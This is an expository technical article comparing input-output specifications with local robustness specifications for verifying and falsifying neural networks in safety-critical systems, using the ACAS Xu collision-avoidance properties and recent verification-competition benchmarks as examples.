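# Input-output specifications and robustness specifications in testing neural networks for safety-critical systems

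## What does it mean to specify and to falsify a neural network?

An input-output specification is a formal requirement that, for every input in one stated set, a trained neural network's output must lie in another stated set. A robustness specification requires that small changes to an input leave the network's classification unchanged. Engineers test networks meant for aircraft, drones, cars or medical devices against both kinds of specification, because high accuracy on test data does not rule out a dangerous input outside that data. Robustness specifications grew out of machine-learning research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that a classifier changes its answer. Input-output specifications follow the older practice of software verification, where a programmer states what must hold before and after a piece of code runs. Many of the fastest search tools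 for neural networks can look only for robustness violations, and much of the research on testing safety-critical networks deals with that limit.

### Networks, properties and counterexamples

After training, a network is a fixed function N: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ, which takes n numbers and returns m numbers. It computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a vector of constants and usually applies a simple non-linear function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero.

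In a classifier, the m outputs are scores, one for each class, and the answer is usually the class with the highest score. A network that reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs and ten outputs, and only the order of the ten scores decides the answer. Other networks return quantities. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, use the example of DroNet, which steers a small drone. It takes a greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels and returns a steering angle and a probability of collision. Neither output is a class, so the requirement "the class must not change" cannot be applied to DroNet as it stands. A specification can instead require, for example, that the steering angle be within 5 degrees of straight ahead whenever the collision probability is at most 0.1.

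A property puts such a requirement into a standard form. It is a pair φ = (X, Y), where X is a set of inputs and Y a set of outputs, and the network satisfies it when

N(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X.

For the drone, X is the set of all possible images, and Y contains every output in which the collision probability exceeds 0.1 or the angle lies between −5 and 5 degrees. Shriver and colleagues express the same idea as a pre-condition and a post-condition. In *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021), a paper on correcting unsafe networks, X is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and Y is a combination of inequalities on the outputs joined by "and" and "or". A specification is a set of properties, and a network satisfies it only if it satisfies all of them.

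A counterexample is an input x in X for which N(x) lies outside Y. One is enough to refute the property, and checking it takes only one run of the network. Showing that no counterexample exists is much harder, because X normally contains infinitely many points and they cannot all be tested one at a time. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that, for ReLU networks and linear constraints, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so no known method of finding one is fast in every case.

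The problem file given to these tools describes what counts as a counterexample rather than the desired behaviour. "Sat" (satisfiable) therefore means that a counterexample exists and the property fails, and "unsat" means that the property holds. The rules of the yearly competition for verification tools follow this convention, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

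### Falsifiers and verifiers

A falsifier is a tool that searches X for a counterexample. If it returns one, the property is false. If it returns none, the property may hold or the search may have missed a counterexample. An adversarial attack, meaning an algorithm that makes small changes to an input until a classifier's output changes, is a falsifier for one type of property, local robustness. A verifier, by contrast, tries to prove the property or else return a counterexample.

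Verifiers and falsifiers are often described as sound or complete, but authors use these terms slightly differently. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) defines them using a satisfaction function, which computes a number from the network's output that is negative exactly when the output lies outside Y. The property holds if the lowest value of this function over X is at least zero. Evaluating the function at any input in X gives an upper bound on that lowest value, and the paper calls a tool sound if the value it reports is a valid upper bound. It calls a tool complete if the tool is guaranteed to find a counterexample whenever one exists. By these definitions, a verifier is sound and complete, while a falsifier is sound but incomplete.

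Tool builders more often apply "sound" and "complete" to the verdict. A sound tool never declares that a property holds when it does not, and a complete tool always reaches a verdict given enough time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an incomplete verifier called SuperSimple, which first looks for a counterexample and then calculates limits that the network's outputs cannot exceed. These limits are looser than the true range. Suppose a property requires an output of at most 1500, and the highest value the network reaches on X is 1490. A calculated limit of 1495 proves the property, but if the limit is 1620, the tool can only answer "unknown", although the property is true.

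SobolBox, a falsifier in the same competition, errs in the opposite direction. It samples inputs, improves the most promising ones and estimates the output range from the outputs it finds, so its estimate can be narrower than the true range. If the true maximum had been 1510 and the highest value found 1480, SobolBox could have wrongly reported "unsat". Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". They are not proofs, but they may help an engineer decide where to look next.

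A proof about a network may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer, because computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, while many verifiers treat networks as functions on exact real numbers. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version of the standard language for writing specifications and lists this as one of the gaps in the first version, which gave users no way to state which kind of number they meant. Katz and colleagues proved that the Reluplex method is sound and complete, but their program used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and they say that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness.

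Counterexamples have the same problem near the boundary. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another, also correctly under the rules, refuted a slightly looser version of it. Since 2026 the input must lie exactly in X. The organisers then run the network on it in one fixed software environment, and the counterexample refutes another tool's proof only if the output violates the property without any tolerance. If the output misses violating the property by at most 0.0001, the tool that found it still earns full points, but other tools' answers stand. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, and the verdict can still depend on the software that runs the network when an input is extremely close to the boundary.

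### Local robustness

The property that adversarial attacks test has a short formula. Take an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), a class c that the network ought to assign to it, and a radius ε. Local robustness in the maximum norm is the property with

X = [x₁ − ε, x₁ + ε] × … × [xₙ − ε, xₙ + ε]

Y = { y : y_c is the largest of y₁, …, yₘ }.

The maximum norm measures the distance between two inputs by the largest difference in any coordinate. Each coordinate can therefore change by up to ε independently of the others, which is why X is a box. In one experiment, Boetius and colleagues used a radius of 0.03 around images of handwritten digits, so each of the 784 pixel values could change by up to 0.03.

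In the formula above, which Bauer-Marquart and colleagues use, c is the desired class, so if the network misclassifies x, then x itself is a counterexample. Katz and colleagues instead require every input in the box to receive the same label as x, whatever that label is, so a network can meet this requirement while misclassifying every input in the box. The two versions are equivalent when the network classifies x correctly.

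Each robustness result also applies to one input and one radius. Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrarily chosen inputs of an aircraft network at five radii. For the first input, Reluplex found that the network's advice could change within a radius of 0.05 and proved that it could not change within 0.025. For three of the other four inputs, it proved robustness even at 0.1, the largest radius tried. They concluded that acceptable radii would have to be set separately for each input.

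### ACAS Xu, the standard test case

That aircraft network belongs to ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. The system advises an aircraft, the "ownship", whether to turn when another aircraft, the "intruder", is nearby. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory of certified avionics hardware. A set of 45 small neural networks can replace the table using less than three megabytes. The networks that researchers test are an early prototype of that replacement.

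Each network takes five inputs:

- the distance from the ownship to the intruder, in feet;
- the angle to the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading;
- the intruder's heading, measured from the ownship's heading;
- the speed of the ownship, in feet per second;
- the speed of the intruder, in feet per second.

Two further quantities, the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated vertically, determine which network to use. The previous advisory has five possible values, and the designers chose nine values between 0 and 100 seconds for the time, so there are 45 networks, one for each combination. Each has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units.

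The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system gives the advisory with the *lowest* score, whereas classifiers usually choose the class with the highest. Local robustness for ACAS Xu therefore means that the same advisory has the lowest score throughout the box.

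Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, and researchers have used them ever since. The first two share an input set. The intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away (about 17 kilometres), the ownship flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 60 feet per second or less. The two angles are free. In words, the intruder is distant and much slower. With y₁ as the score for clear of conflict, the output sets are:

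- Property 1: y₁ ≤ 1500. The score for clear of conflict stays at or below a fixed ceiling.
- Property 2: y₁ ≤ the largest of y₂, …, y₅. Clear of conflict never has the highest score of the five, which would make it the least advised action.

An invented output shows that a network can satisfy one property and violate the other. Suppose the scores, in the order given above, are 1480, 1200, 1300, 1100 and 1250. Property 1 holds because 1480 is below the ceiling, but Property 2 fails because 1480 is the highest score. The system would advise a strong left turn. If the first score were 1240 instead, both properties would hold, but the system would still advise a strong left turn with the intruder 17 kilometres away. Neither property requires the network to advise clear of conflict; they exclude only some of the bad scores the network could give it.

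A small mistake in writing a property can make it trivially true. Property 2 must compare y₁ only with the other four scores, as it does in SpecRepair. The formula in the appendix to Boetius and colleagues' paper compares y₁ with all five scores, including y₁ itself. Since y₁ ≤ y₁ is always true, no network could violate that version.

Reluplex proved property 1 for 41 of the 45 networks, which took about four and a half days of total computing time, and timed out on the other four. Property 2 applies to the 36 networks whose previous advisory was anything other than "clear of conflict", and Reluplex found counterexamples for 35 of them. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even for a distant intruder. The counterexamples were genuine, and they put the property in doubt.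 ACAS Xu nevertheless remains a standard benchmark. The 2026 competition ran properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each.

### Another meaning of "robustness"

Engineers who test control systems use "robustness" differently, to mean a number that measures by how much a recorded behaviour, or signal, satisfies or violates a requirement. They often write requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time, such as "the speed stays at or below 60 for the next thirty seconds". *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives the usual rules for calculating robustness. The score for a requirement that a value v stay at or below a limit is the limit minus v. "And" takes the smaller of two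 scores, "or" takes the larger, and "always" takes the lowest score over the period. Under the speed requirement above, a drive that peaks at 57 has a robustness of 3, and one that peaks at 64 has a robustness of −4.

A positive score means that the behaviour meets the requirement, and a negative score means that it does not. In *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022), a robot's movement that meets its requirement scores 0.1, and one that enters a forbidden region scores −0.05. According to *Causality-Aided Falsification* (2017), this scoring started the research on falsification by optimisation, in which a program looks for violations by minimising the score.

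Temporal logic and work on classifiers both use "robustness" to describe tolerance of disturbance, but they consider disturbances to different things. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) explains the robustness degree as the amount by which one can disturb a signal before the requirement's truth value changes. That signal is the behaviour being judged, whereas work on classifiers considers disturbances to the network's input. Scored in the temporal-logic manner, an ACAS Xu output under property 1 would have a robustness of 1500 − y₁. A large value would show that this output is far below the ceiling, but would give no information about the advice for a slightly different angle or speed. The closest relative of temporal-logic robustness in the neural-network literature is the satisfaction function, which SpecRepair builds from the same minimum and maximum rules.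 A program that minimises temporal-logic robustness can search for violations of whatever requirement the formula expresses, while an attack on a classifier's robustness searches only for a change of class.

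## Is a robustness specification a special case of an input-output specification?

Local robustness is one kind of input-output property, but many input-output properties are not robustness properties. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues base their case for SpecRepair on this difference. They observe that most attack algorithms, and several methods of correcting networks, handle only classification robustness, and they call it "essential to target the more general formal safety properties". They are right that input-output specifications can express more than robustness specifications. But their advice is practical only if someone can write the more general requirement down, which is feasible for a collision-avoidance system and very hard for a network that processes photographs.

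### Local robustness in the general form

The box of radius ε around an input is already the kind of input set that SpecRepair's general form uses. Only the output set needs rewriting, because every basic condition on the outputs must have the form g(y) ≥ 0, where g is a function that a program can compute from them. For a desired class c, set

g_j(y) = y_c − y_j for every class j other than c,

and require all the g_j to be at least zero. For a network that reads handwritten digits, this gives 784 intervals and nine comparisons, with no "or" anywhere. The satisfaction function is the smallest of the nine differences, which is the lead of the desired class over its closest rival. If an image of a 3 scores 7.1 for "3", 6.4 for "8" and less for every other digit, the lead is 0.7. A counterexample is an image in the box for which the lead is negative.

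Practitioners write robustness specifications as input-output specifications. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) describes a test that gives the verifier Marabou an interval around each data point and the condition that the target class must score higher than any other. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats local robustness as a common example of an input-output specification.

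The version of robustness in the Reluplex paper requires every input in the box to receive the same label as x. To write this as an input-output specification, the engineer first runs the network on x and uses the class it returns as c. The result is still a pair (X, Y), but Y now depends on the network under test, so the requirement changes if retraining changes the class the network returns for x.

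A local robustness specification is a special case of an input-output specification under the general definition, where X may be any set, but not in every tool's input format. For example, a format that accepts only boxes cannot exactly describe a Euclidean ball, which is round. Shriver and colleagues came across a robustness property for digit images that also limits how much the noise may differ between neighbouring pixels. Their method covers that property in principle, but their program cannot handle it because it accepts only boxes. Global robustness is not a special case even under the general definition, because it compares two runs of the network, as *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) explains.

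### What robustness properties leave out

A classifier's answer depends only on the order of its scores, so robustness checks give no information about their size. Suppose an ACAS Xu network satisfies property 1, which limits the score for "clear of conflict" to 1500, and this score reaches 1480 for some input in the property's input set. Adding 1000 to all five outputs requires changing only the five constants in the last layer. The advisory with the lowest score stays the same for every input, so every robustness check gives the same result as before. But the score of 1480 becomes 2480, which violates property 1. Therefore, no set of robustness checks can determine whether a network satisfies property 1.

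Some networks output a quantity rather than a class. DroNet outputs a steering angle, and Shriver and colleagues give the example of a network that sets a vehicle's speed, where a safety property might require that the output never exceed the vehicle's maximum physical speed. For such outputs, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, propose a numerical version of robustness, in which every output stays within a stated tolerance of its value at the reference input. They checked one ACAS Xu network at five points with a radius of 0.018. The scores stayed within a tolerance of 0.01 at three of the points, 0.02 at four and 0.03 at all five. This check also fits the form (X, Y). It detects sudden jumps but cannot detect a value that is wrong throughout the box, so a controller that outputs 300 kilometres per hour for every input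 would pass at every point and every radius.

**"Never this class."** Property 3 for ACAS Xu concerns an intruder directly ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and flying towards the ownship. The network must not advise "clear of conflict". Since the lowest score wins, at least one of the other four scores must be lower than y₁:

y₂ < y₁ or y₃ < y₁ or y₄ < y₁ or y₅ < y₁.

Robustness joins its comparisons with "and", whereas this condition joins them with "or". A network may advise a strong left turn in one part of the region and a strong right turn in another, and still satisfy property 3. A robustness check on the same region would report this change as a violation, although either turn may be a sensible way to avoid a head-on collision. Robustness with "strong left" as the desired class would imply property 3, but it is a much stronger condition. A tool that searches for any change of class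 would return inputs irrelevant to property 3, and it would find nothing if the network advised "clear of conflict" throughout the region, even though that violates the property.

The input region of an input-output specification need not be a ball around a labelled example. A robustness box extends equally far from its centre in every coordinate, and its centre is an input whose class is known. The box in property 5, which concerns a nearby intruder approaching from the left, includes intruder speeds from 0 to 400 feet per second but only 0.005 radians of heading. That is a third of the speeds and less than a thousandth of the headings in property 7, which covers every heading and intruder speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. Property 6 covers intruders well to the left or well to the right, so its input set consists of two separate boxes and has no single centre that a robustness check could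 use. Katz and colleagues did not need a data point in any of these regions to write the properties.

*Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (Cohen and Stricman, 2022) allows the output condition to mention the input as well as the output. For example, a driving network might have to choose a speed no higher than that of the car in front, which it receives as an input. The permitted outputs then vary with the input, so a single fixed set Y cannot describe them. Shriver and colleagues solve this by extending the network to return its inputs alongside its outputs. Y can then contain every combination in which the chosen speed is at most the measured one. Local robustness has no such dependence on the input, because the desired class is the same everywhere in the box.

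### Narrow and wide uses of "robustness"

In the narrow sense, robustness concerns a ball of radius ε around one given input. None of the ten ACAS Xu properties is a robustness property in that sense, and Katz and colleagues tested local robustness as a separate class of properties. Shriver and colleagues define a robustness property more broadly, as one that requires all inputs in some region to receive the same class, whatever the region's shape and whether or not it contains a labelled example. They define a reachability property as one that requires inputs from a given region to produce outputs in a given region, and they sort the ten properties as follows.

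| Property | Situation | Requirement | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for clear of conflict at most 1500 | Reachability |
| 2 | Intruder distant and much slower | Clear of conflict does not have the highest score | Reachability |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead, flying towards the ownship | Not clear of conflict | Reachability |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, flying away more slowly than the ownship | Not clear of conflict | Reachability |
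| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Robustness |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Clear of conflict | Robustness |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Reachability |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | Reachability |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | Robustness |
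| 10 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | Robustness |

Shriver and colleagues describe reachability properties as constraints on output values rather than on classes, a description that fits some of the six better than others. Only property 1 depends on the size of a score, while checking property 2 requires knowing which score is highest. An engineer can check properties 3, 4, 7 and 8 from the advisory alone. These four fall outside robustness because they permit more than one advisory. In this list, "reachability" in effect means every property that does not require one particular advisory.

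Reversing one inequality sign can turn a property that requires a particular output to win into one that excludes it. Property 5 requires y₅, the score for a strong right turn, to be less than or equal to each of the other scores. The table in SpecRepair's appendix instead has "greater than or equal to the smallest of the others". It also reverses the sign in properties 6, 9 and 10. Read literally, its version of property 5 forbids a strong right turn except in a tie, which is nearly the opposite of what Katz and colleagues wrote.

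Robustness tools can be said to cover four of the ten ACAS Xu properties in the wide sense, but none in the narrow sense. In either sense, they do not cover properties 1 to 4, 7 and 8 unless an engineer first rewrites the network and the property together.

### A network can pass either test and fail the other

An invented braking system illustrates how much the two kinds of test can differ. Its network has one input x between 0 and 1, which measures how close an obstacle is, and chooses between "continue" and "brake". The written requirement is that the network must choose "brake" whenever x is at least 0.8. The engineers also have three examples labelled "continue", at x = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. They check robustness with ε = 0.03, so the boxes around them are [0.17, 0.23], [0.47, 0.53] and [0.72, 0.78].

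Network A always outputs "continue". It passes all three robustness checks because its output is correct and constant in each box. But it violates the requirement at every input from 0.8 to 1, and a vehicle it controlled would drive into every obstacle.

Network B chooses "brake" from x = 0.77 upwards, so it meets the requirement with a small margin. Its answer at 0.75 is correct, but the box around that point extends to 0.78, so the inputs from 0.77 to 0.78 are counterexamples to robustness. They may not indicate a fault, because the requirement allows either answer below 0.8. Katz and colleagues raise the same difficulty in their paper on adversarial robustness, noting that even a tiny radius may be acceptable near the boundary between two classes. A radius of 0.01 would let network B pass, but to justify it the engineers would need to know roughly where braking ought to begin, which they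 cannot learn from the labelled points alone.

Adding an example at 0.9 with the label "brake" would reveal the fault in network A, which misclassifies it. But a network C that brakes only between 0.87 and 0.93 passes all four robustness checks and still fails to brake at 0.85 or 0.98. In this example, adding more labelled points can close the gaps between the boxes. Boxes around 0.83, 0.89, 0.95 and 0.97 cover everything from 0.8 to 1, so a network that is robust at those four points, with "brake" as the desired class, provably meets the requirement.

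### Can enough robustness checks cover a region?

Covering a region is easy with one input and quickly becomes expensive with more. Suppose that a requirement applies to a box with five inputs, each ranging from 0 to 1. A ball of radius 0.03 in the maximum norm is 0.06 wide, and 1/0.06 is about 16.7, so covering each side takes 17 balls. The whole box takes

17⁵ = 1,419,857 balls.

No other arrangement of the balls can reduce this number. With 17 evenly spaced points along each side, neighbouring points are 1/16 = 0.0625 apart. No ball of width 0.06 can contain two points of the resulting grid, so each of the 17⁵ points needs its own ball. At one second per check, checking them all would take more than 16 days on one machine. For the 784 inputs of a digit image, the corresponding number of balls has 965 digits. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) calls covering a high-dimensional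 input space with finitely many neighbourhoods impractical, and adds that robustness in some neighbourhoods does not imply robustness in others.

The engineer also cannot always save effort by using larger balls, because a ball that extends beyond the region may include inputs for which another answer is correct, as the ball around 0.75 did for network B. In property 5, for example, a ball that stays within the permitted headings is less than 0.001 wide when the inputs are rescaled so that each range in property 7 has width 1. Filling property 5's box would take about 23 million such balls, whereas the input-output form describes the box with ten numbers.

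Each ball also needs a known correct class, and neighbouring balls in a complete cover touch or overlap. If two neighbours had different correct classes, the network would have to assign both classes to the inputs they share, which it could do only if the classes tied exactly. A complete cover can therefore establish only that one class wins throughout a connected region. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) makes the related point that local robustness cannot hold at every point unless the model is degenerate, because some inputs always lie arbitrarily close to a boundary between classes. A cover could prove robustness properties in the wide sense, such as properties 5 and 10. It could not express the choice of advisories that properties 3 and 8 allow, and it would not test the limit in property 1, even if millions of checks succeeded.

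Engineers have used a cover for ACAS Xu, under favourable conditions. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that divided the input space into boxes along the grid of the original lookup table. For each box, verifiers checked whether the advisories the network could produce agreed with the table. Where they could not confirm agreement, the system stored the table's entries and consulted them before the network. The study fixed both aircraft speeds and set the time until loss of vertical separation to zero, which left three varying inputs, but it still needed 304,000 boxes. The lookup table supplied the correct answer for each box. Most networks have no such table, and where one exists, it is already a complete written specification.

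Christensen and colleagues instead compared their networks with a table at every point of a finer grid. This covers all the stored cases but guarantees agreement only at the grid points, whereas the boxes in the earlier study also covered the inputs between points.

With ordinary data sets, the balls do not come close to covering the inputs that matter. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, measured the distances between images of the same handwritten digit. For every digit, even the two closest images were considerably farther apart than 0.05, the largest radius used in the 2021 verification competition. They report that neighbourhoods of the training images covered 0% of the test images. Passing a robustness check around every training image would therefore prove nothing about how a network classifies the test images.

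Geng and colleagues propose describing the region by the network's internal behaviour instead. For each digit, they record which ReLU units are active for nearly all training images of that digit, and which are inactive for nearly all of them. The region consists of every image that produces the same pattern. For the digit 1, they prove that the network never misclassifies an image in this region, which contains 959 of the 1,135 test images of that digit (84%). This is robustness in the wide sense, since one class is required throughout a region, although the region is not a ball. However, the region depends on the network's weights, so retraining would change which images the guarantee covers.

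### The case for robustness

A robustness specification needs only labelled data and a radius, so nobody has to write down what the system should do in each situation. Katz and colleagues give this as their reason for studying robustness. They argue that obtaining a specification is a key difficulty in verifying software, and that smooth behaviour is desirable in every network, while other properties have to be written by hand for each system.

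Robustness specifications have a decisive advantage for images because the input set is so hard to define. No list of limits on pixel values describes "every photograph that contains a pedestrian", for example. Geng and colleagues argue that writing a proper specification over such inputs is no easier than programming a solution to the original task, which machine learning was meant to avoid. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, likewise describe functional specifications for images and text as often impractical, if not impossible, while local robustness remains well defined. They also see the field's focus on robustness as a limitation, and they built CAISAR partly so that engineers could specify other kinds of properties.

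Robustness checks can also reveal faults that a written requirement misses. In the braking example, a network that always brakes satisfies the requirement because it outputs "brake" whenever x is at least 0.8, but the vehicle would never move. The three labelled examples expose this fault because their correct answer is "continue". This works only if the check compares the network's answers with the correct class. If it only requires every input in the box to receive the same answer as the centre, the network that always brakes passes.

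A requirement can also leave some regions of the input space uncovered. A network that meets the braking requirement might still switch between "brake" and "continue" several times near x = 0.5, but it would then fail the robustness check at 0.5. Engineers who have both a written requirement and labelled data therefore have good reason to put both into one specification.

In SpecRepair's experiments, the available information determined the choice of specification. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested ACAS Xu networks against the properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for them. For handwritten digits and the small colour photographs in the CIFAR10 data set, they used local robustness around individual images.

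## Which requirements do safety-critical networks have to meet in practice?

Networks that steer a vehicle, estimate wear or help run a power grid have to keep physical quantities within limits, most of which cannot be expressed as robustness specifications. Researchers still test for robustness far more often than for anything else, mainly because so many of their test networks classify images. The two kinds of requirement can be counted in benchmarks, the collections of networks and properties that researchers use to compare tools. European aviation guidance calls for evidence that networks meet both kinds.

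### What researchers tested up to 2021

In 2021, Shriver and colleagues sorted the properties in 17 existing benchmarks by type. They took the benchmarks from the evaluations of five verifiers, the 2020 verification competition and four other recent papers. They found that local robustness properties formed the majority in ten of the 17 and concluded that the properties then in use had limited diversity.

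The other seven benchmarks are more varied. Six of the ten ACAS Xu properties are reachability properties, as are four of the seven in a benchmark on handwritten digits. A third benchmark limits a self-driving car network's output on inputs close to given images. Three more require the outputs of a network and a copy with less precise weights to stay within a tolerance of each other. The last concerns how an adaptive cruise control system behaves over time, and is the only one of the 17 that Shriver and colleagues' method could not handle at all.

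Counting individual properties makes the imbalance look much greater. The survey's totals add up to 6,631 properties, of which 6,099 (92%) concern robustness. But about half of all the properties come from evaluating a single verifier on small image classifiers. A robustness property needs only a labelled image and a radius, so the 92% reflects how easy these properties are to produce as well as how much researchers care about them.

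### The competition benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

The yearly verification competition provides a more recent list. Kaulen and colleagues list 25 benchmarks for 2025, and Ladner and colleagues list 30 for 2026. Most benchmarks come with a description by their proposers, which the table below uses to sort them. A benchmark counts as "robustness only" if every property in it requires the network to keep one stated class, or to go on detecting one stated object, while a given image or sentence varies. It counts under "other requirements" if the description includes any other condition on the outputs. Four benchmarks form a separate group because their proposers designed them to test or compare the tools. One of these, SAT ReLU, turns random logic puzzles with known answers into networks.

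| What the benchmark tests | 2025 | 2026 | Problems in 2026 | Benchmarks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness only | 10 | 11 | 2,227 | CIFAR100, TinyImageNet, ViT, VGGNet16, CORA, traffic signs, YOLO, MetaRoom, distribution shift, safeNLP, certified training |
| Other requirements | 8 | 8 | 684 | ACAS Xu, Collins RUL, ml4acopf, LSNC-ReLU, cersyve, NN4Sys, LinearizeNN, cGAN |
| The tools themselves | 4 | 4 | 312 | SAT ReLU, SoundnessBench, ReluSplitter, TLL Verify Bench |
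| No description published | 3 | 7 | 395 | Malware classification, monotonic ACAS Xu, adaptive cruise control and four others |
| Total | 25 | 30 | 3,618 | |

Without the last two groups, eight of the 19 benchmarks in 2026 (42%) test something other than robustness. They contain only 23% of the individual problems, partly because safeNLP, a benchmark on sentences, has 1,080 problems. The rule may make the count of eight slightly too high, because ACAS Xu and Collins RUL also include some robustness properties. But the names "monotonic ACAS Xu" and "adaptive cruise control" suggest that at least two of the undescribed benchmarks also test something other than robustness. The range of properties has clearly widened since the 2020 competition, where only ACAS Xu had properties other than robustness.

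These counts measure what researchers test, which may differ from what industry needs. Volunteers propose the benchmarks, and a benchmark enters the competition's main track only if at least half of the participating tool teams vote for it. Teams have little reason to vote for problems their tools cannot read. The individual benchmarks are more informative than the totals, because several come from people who work on the system in question.

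### Requirements on physical quantities

**Component life.** Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-equipment manufacturer, proposed a benchmark on remaining useful life, which is how much longer a part such as a bearing or an engine will last. Three networks read sensor measurements taken at several successive moments, 400 to 800 numbers in all, and return a single estimate. With reliable estimates, an airline could replace parts according to their condition instead of a fixed schedule. An estimate that is too high could leave a worn part in service. The proposers wrote three types of property:

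- *Robustness.* Between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%, and the estimate must not change too much. The output is a quantity, so this is robustness in the numerical sense.
- *Monotonicity.* Inputs shift in one direction by 5% to 20% from a given point, and the estimate must move in the expected direction. For example, stronger vibration should not lengthen a bearing's estimated life.
- *"If-then" ranges.* If the inputs lie in certain ranges, the estimate must lie in an expected range.

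A network that returned the same estimate for every input would pass all the robustness checks, and also the monotonicity checks if they allow the estimate to stay the same. It would fail at least one if-then property, as long as no single value lies in all the expected ranges. Of the three types, only the if-then properties do not start from a recorded data point, so somebody has to know what a plausible estimate would be.

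**Power grids.** The benchmark ml4acopf tests networks that predict solutions to the AC optimal power flow problem, in which a grid operator looks for the best way to meet demand within the limits of the equipment. The inputs are the loads on the grid. The properties limit how far a predicted solution may violate four kinds of constraint:

- the power entering and leaving each node must balance;
- the flow along each line must stay within its limits;
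- each generator's output must stay within its range;
- each voltage must stay within its range.

Calculating some of these violations requires sines, cosines and squares, which the competition's specification format did not support. The proposers therefore extended the network with a second part that calculates the violations, and the output condition became a simple limit on their size.

The input set resembles a robustness box, because it contains small changes to a load profile for which a valid solution exists. Requiring the same prediction across the set would be a mistake, though, because generation has to rise with demand to keep the power balanced.

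The numbers in these properties are less realistic than the constraints. The researchers who proposed them acknowledge that their changes in load do not exactly match physical laws. They also chose the size of the changes and the permitted violation by testing how easily a standard attack found a counterexample. A proof shows that the violation stays below the permitted limit, but a grid operator might need a stricter one.

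**Stability of controllers.** LSNC-ReLU concerns a network that controls a simulated drone moving in two dimensions. To prove that a controller brings the drone to a target state, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V. It assigns a number to each state, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, much like the height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl. If every step the drone takes lowers V, the drone cannot climb out of the bowl. With f(x) as the state that follows x under the network's control, the condition is

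V(f(x)) < V(x) for every state x with c₁ < V(x) < c₂.

The two limits define a ring around the target, and the benchmark contains 80 problems with randomly chosen rings. Both the controller and V are neural networks. The benchmark also replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them, so that a verifier only has to handle ReLU units. A proof therefore applies to the drone only as far as this approximation is accurate.

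Testing the controller alone for robustness could show that similar states receive similar commands, but not whether those commands bring the drone closer to the target, because that depends on how the drone moves.

A related benchmark, cersyve, covers nine control tasks. Each of its networks combines a controller, a model of the system and a safety certificate, which is a function that marks out a set of safe states. The properties require that every state in that set meets the safety constraints and that the system never leaves the set once it is inside. Both conditions must hold throughout the bounded space of possible states. According to its proposers, most other benchmarks cover small neighbourhoods of data points or, like ACAS Xu, only part of the state space.

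**Error bounds in software.** NN4Sys contains networks that replace parts of ordinary computer systems. One kind, a learned index, predicts where a database has stored a record. Each of its properties gives an interval of inputs and the interval in which the predicted position must fall. If the prediction is never more than 50 places off, the database can always find the record by searching 101 places, but a single larger error could make it miss a record that exists. Other NN4Sys networks estimate how many records a query will return or set the quality of a video stream. Their properties also limit the error, and some require a larger output for a larger input.

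This benchmark shows how much proposers may have to simplify a system before verification tools can check it. A real learned index uses several networks arranged in a tree, and the first network's prediction determines which network runs next. Because the tools handle this selection badly or not at all, the proposers replaced the tree with one larger network, and a proof about that network gives no guarantee for the original tree.

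### Why image networks are mostly tested for robustness

Ten of the eleven robustness-only benchmarks in 2026 use images, and the other, safeNLP, uses sentences. The eight benchmarks with other requirements take numbers as input rather than photographs. These are either quantities with a known meaning, such as speeds, loads and sensor readings, or a few numbers from which a second network generates an image.

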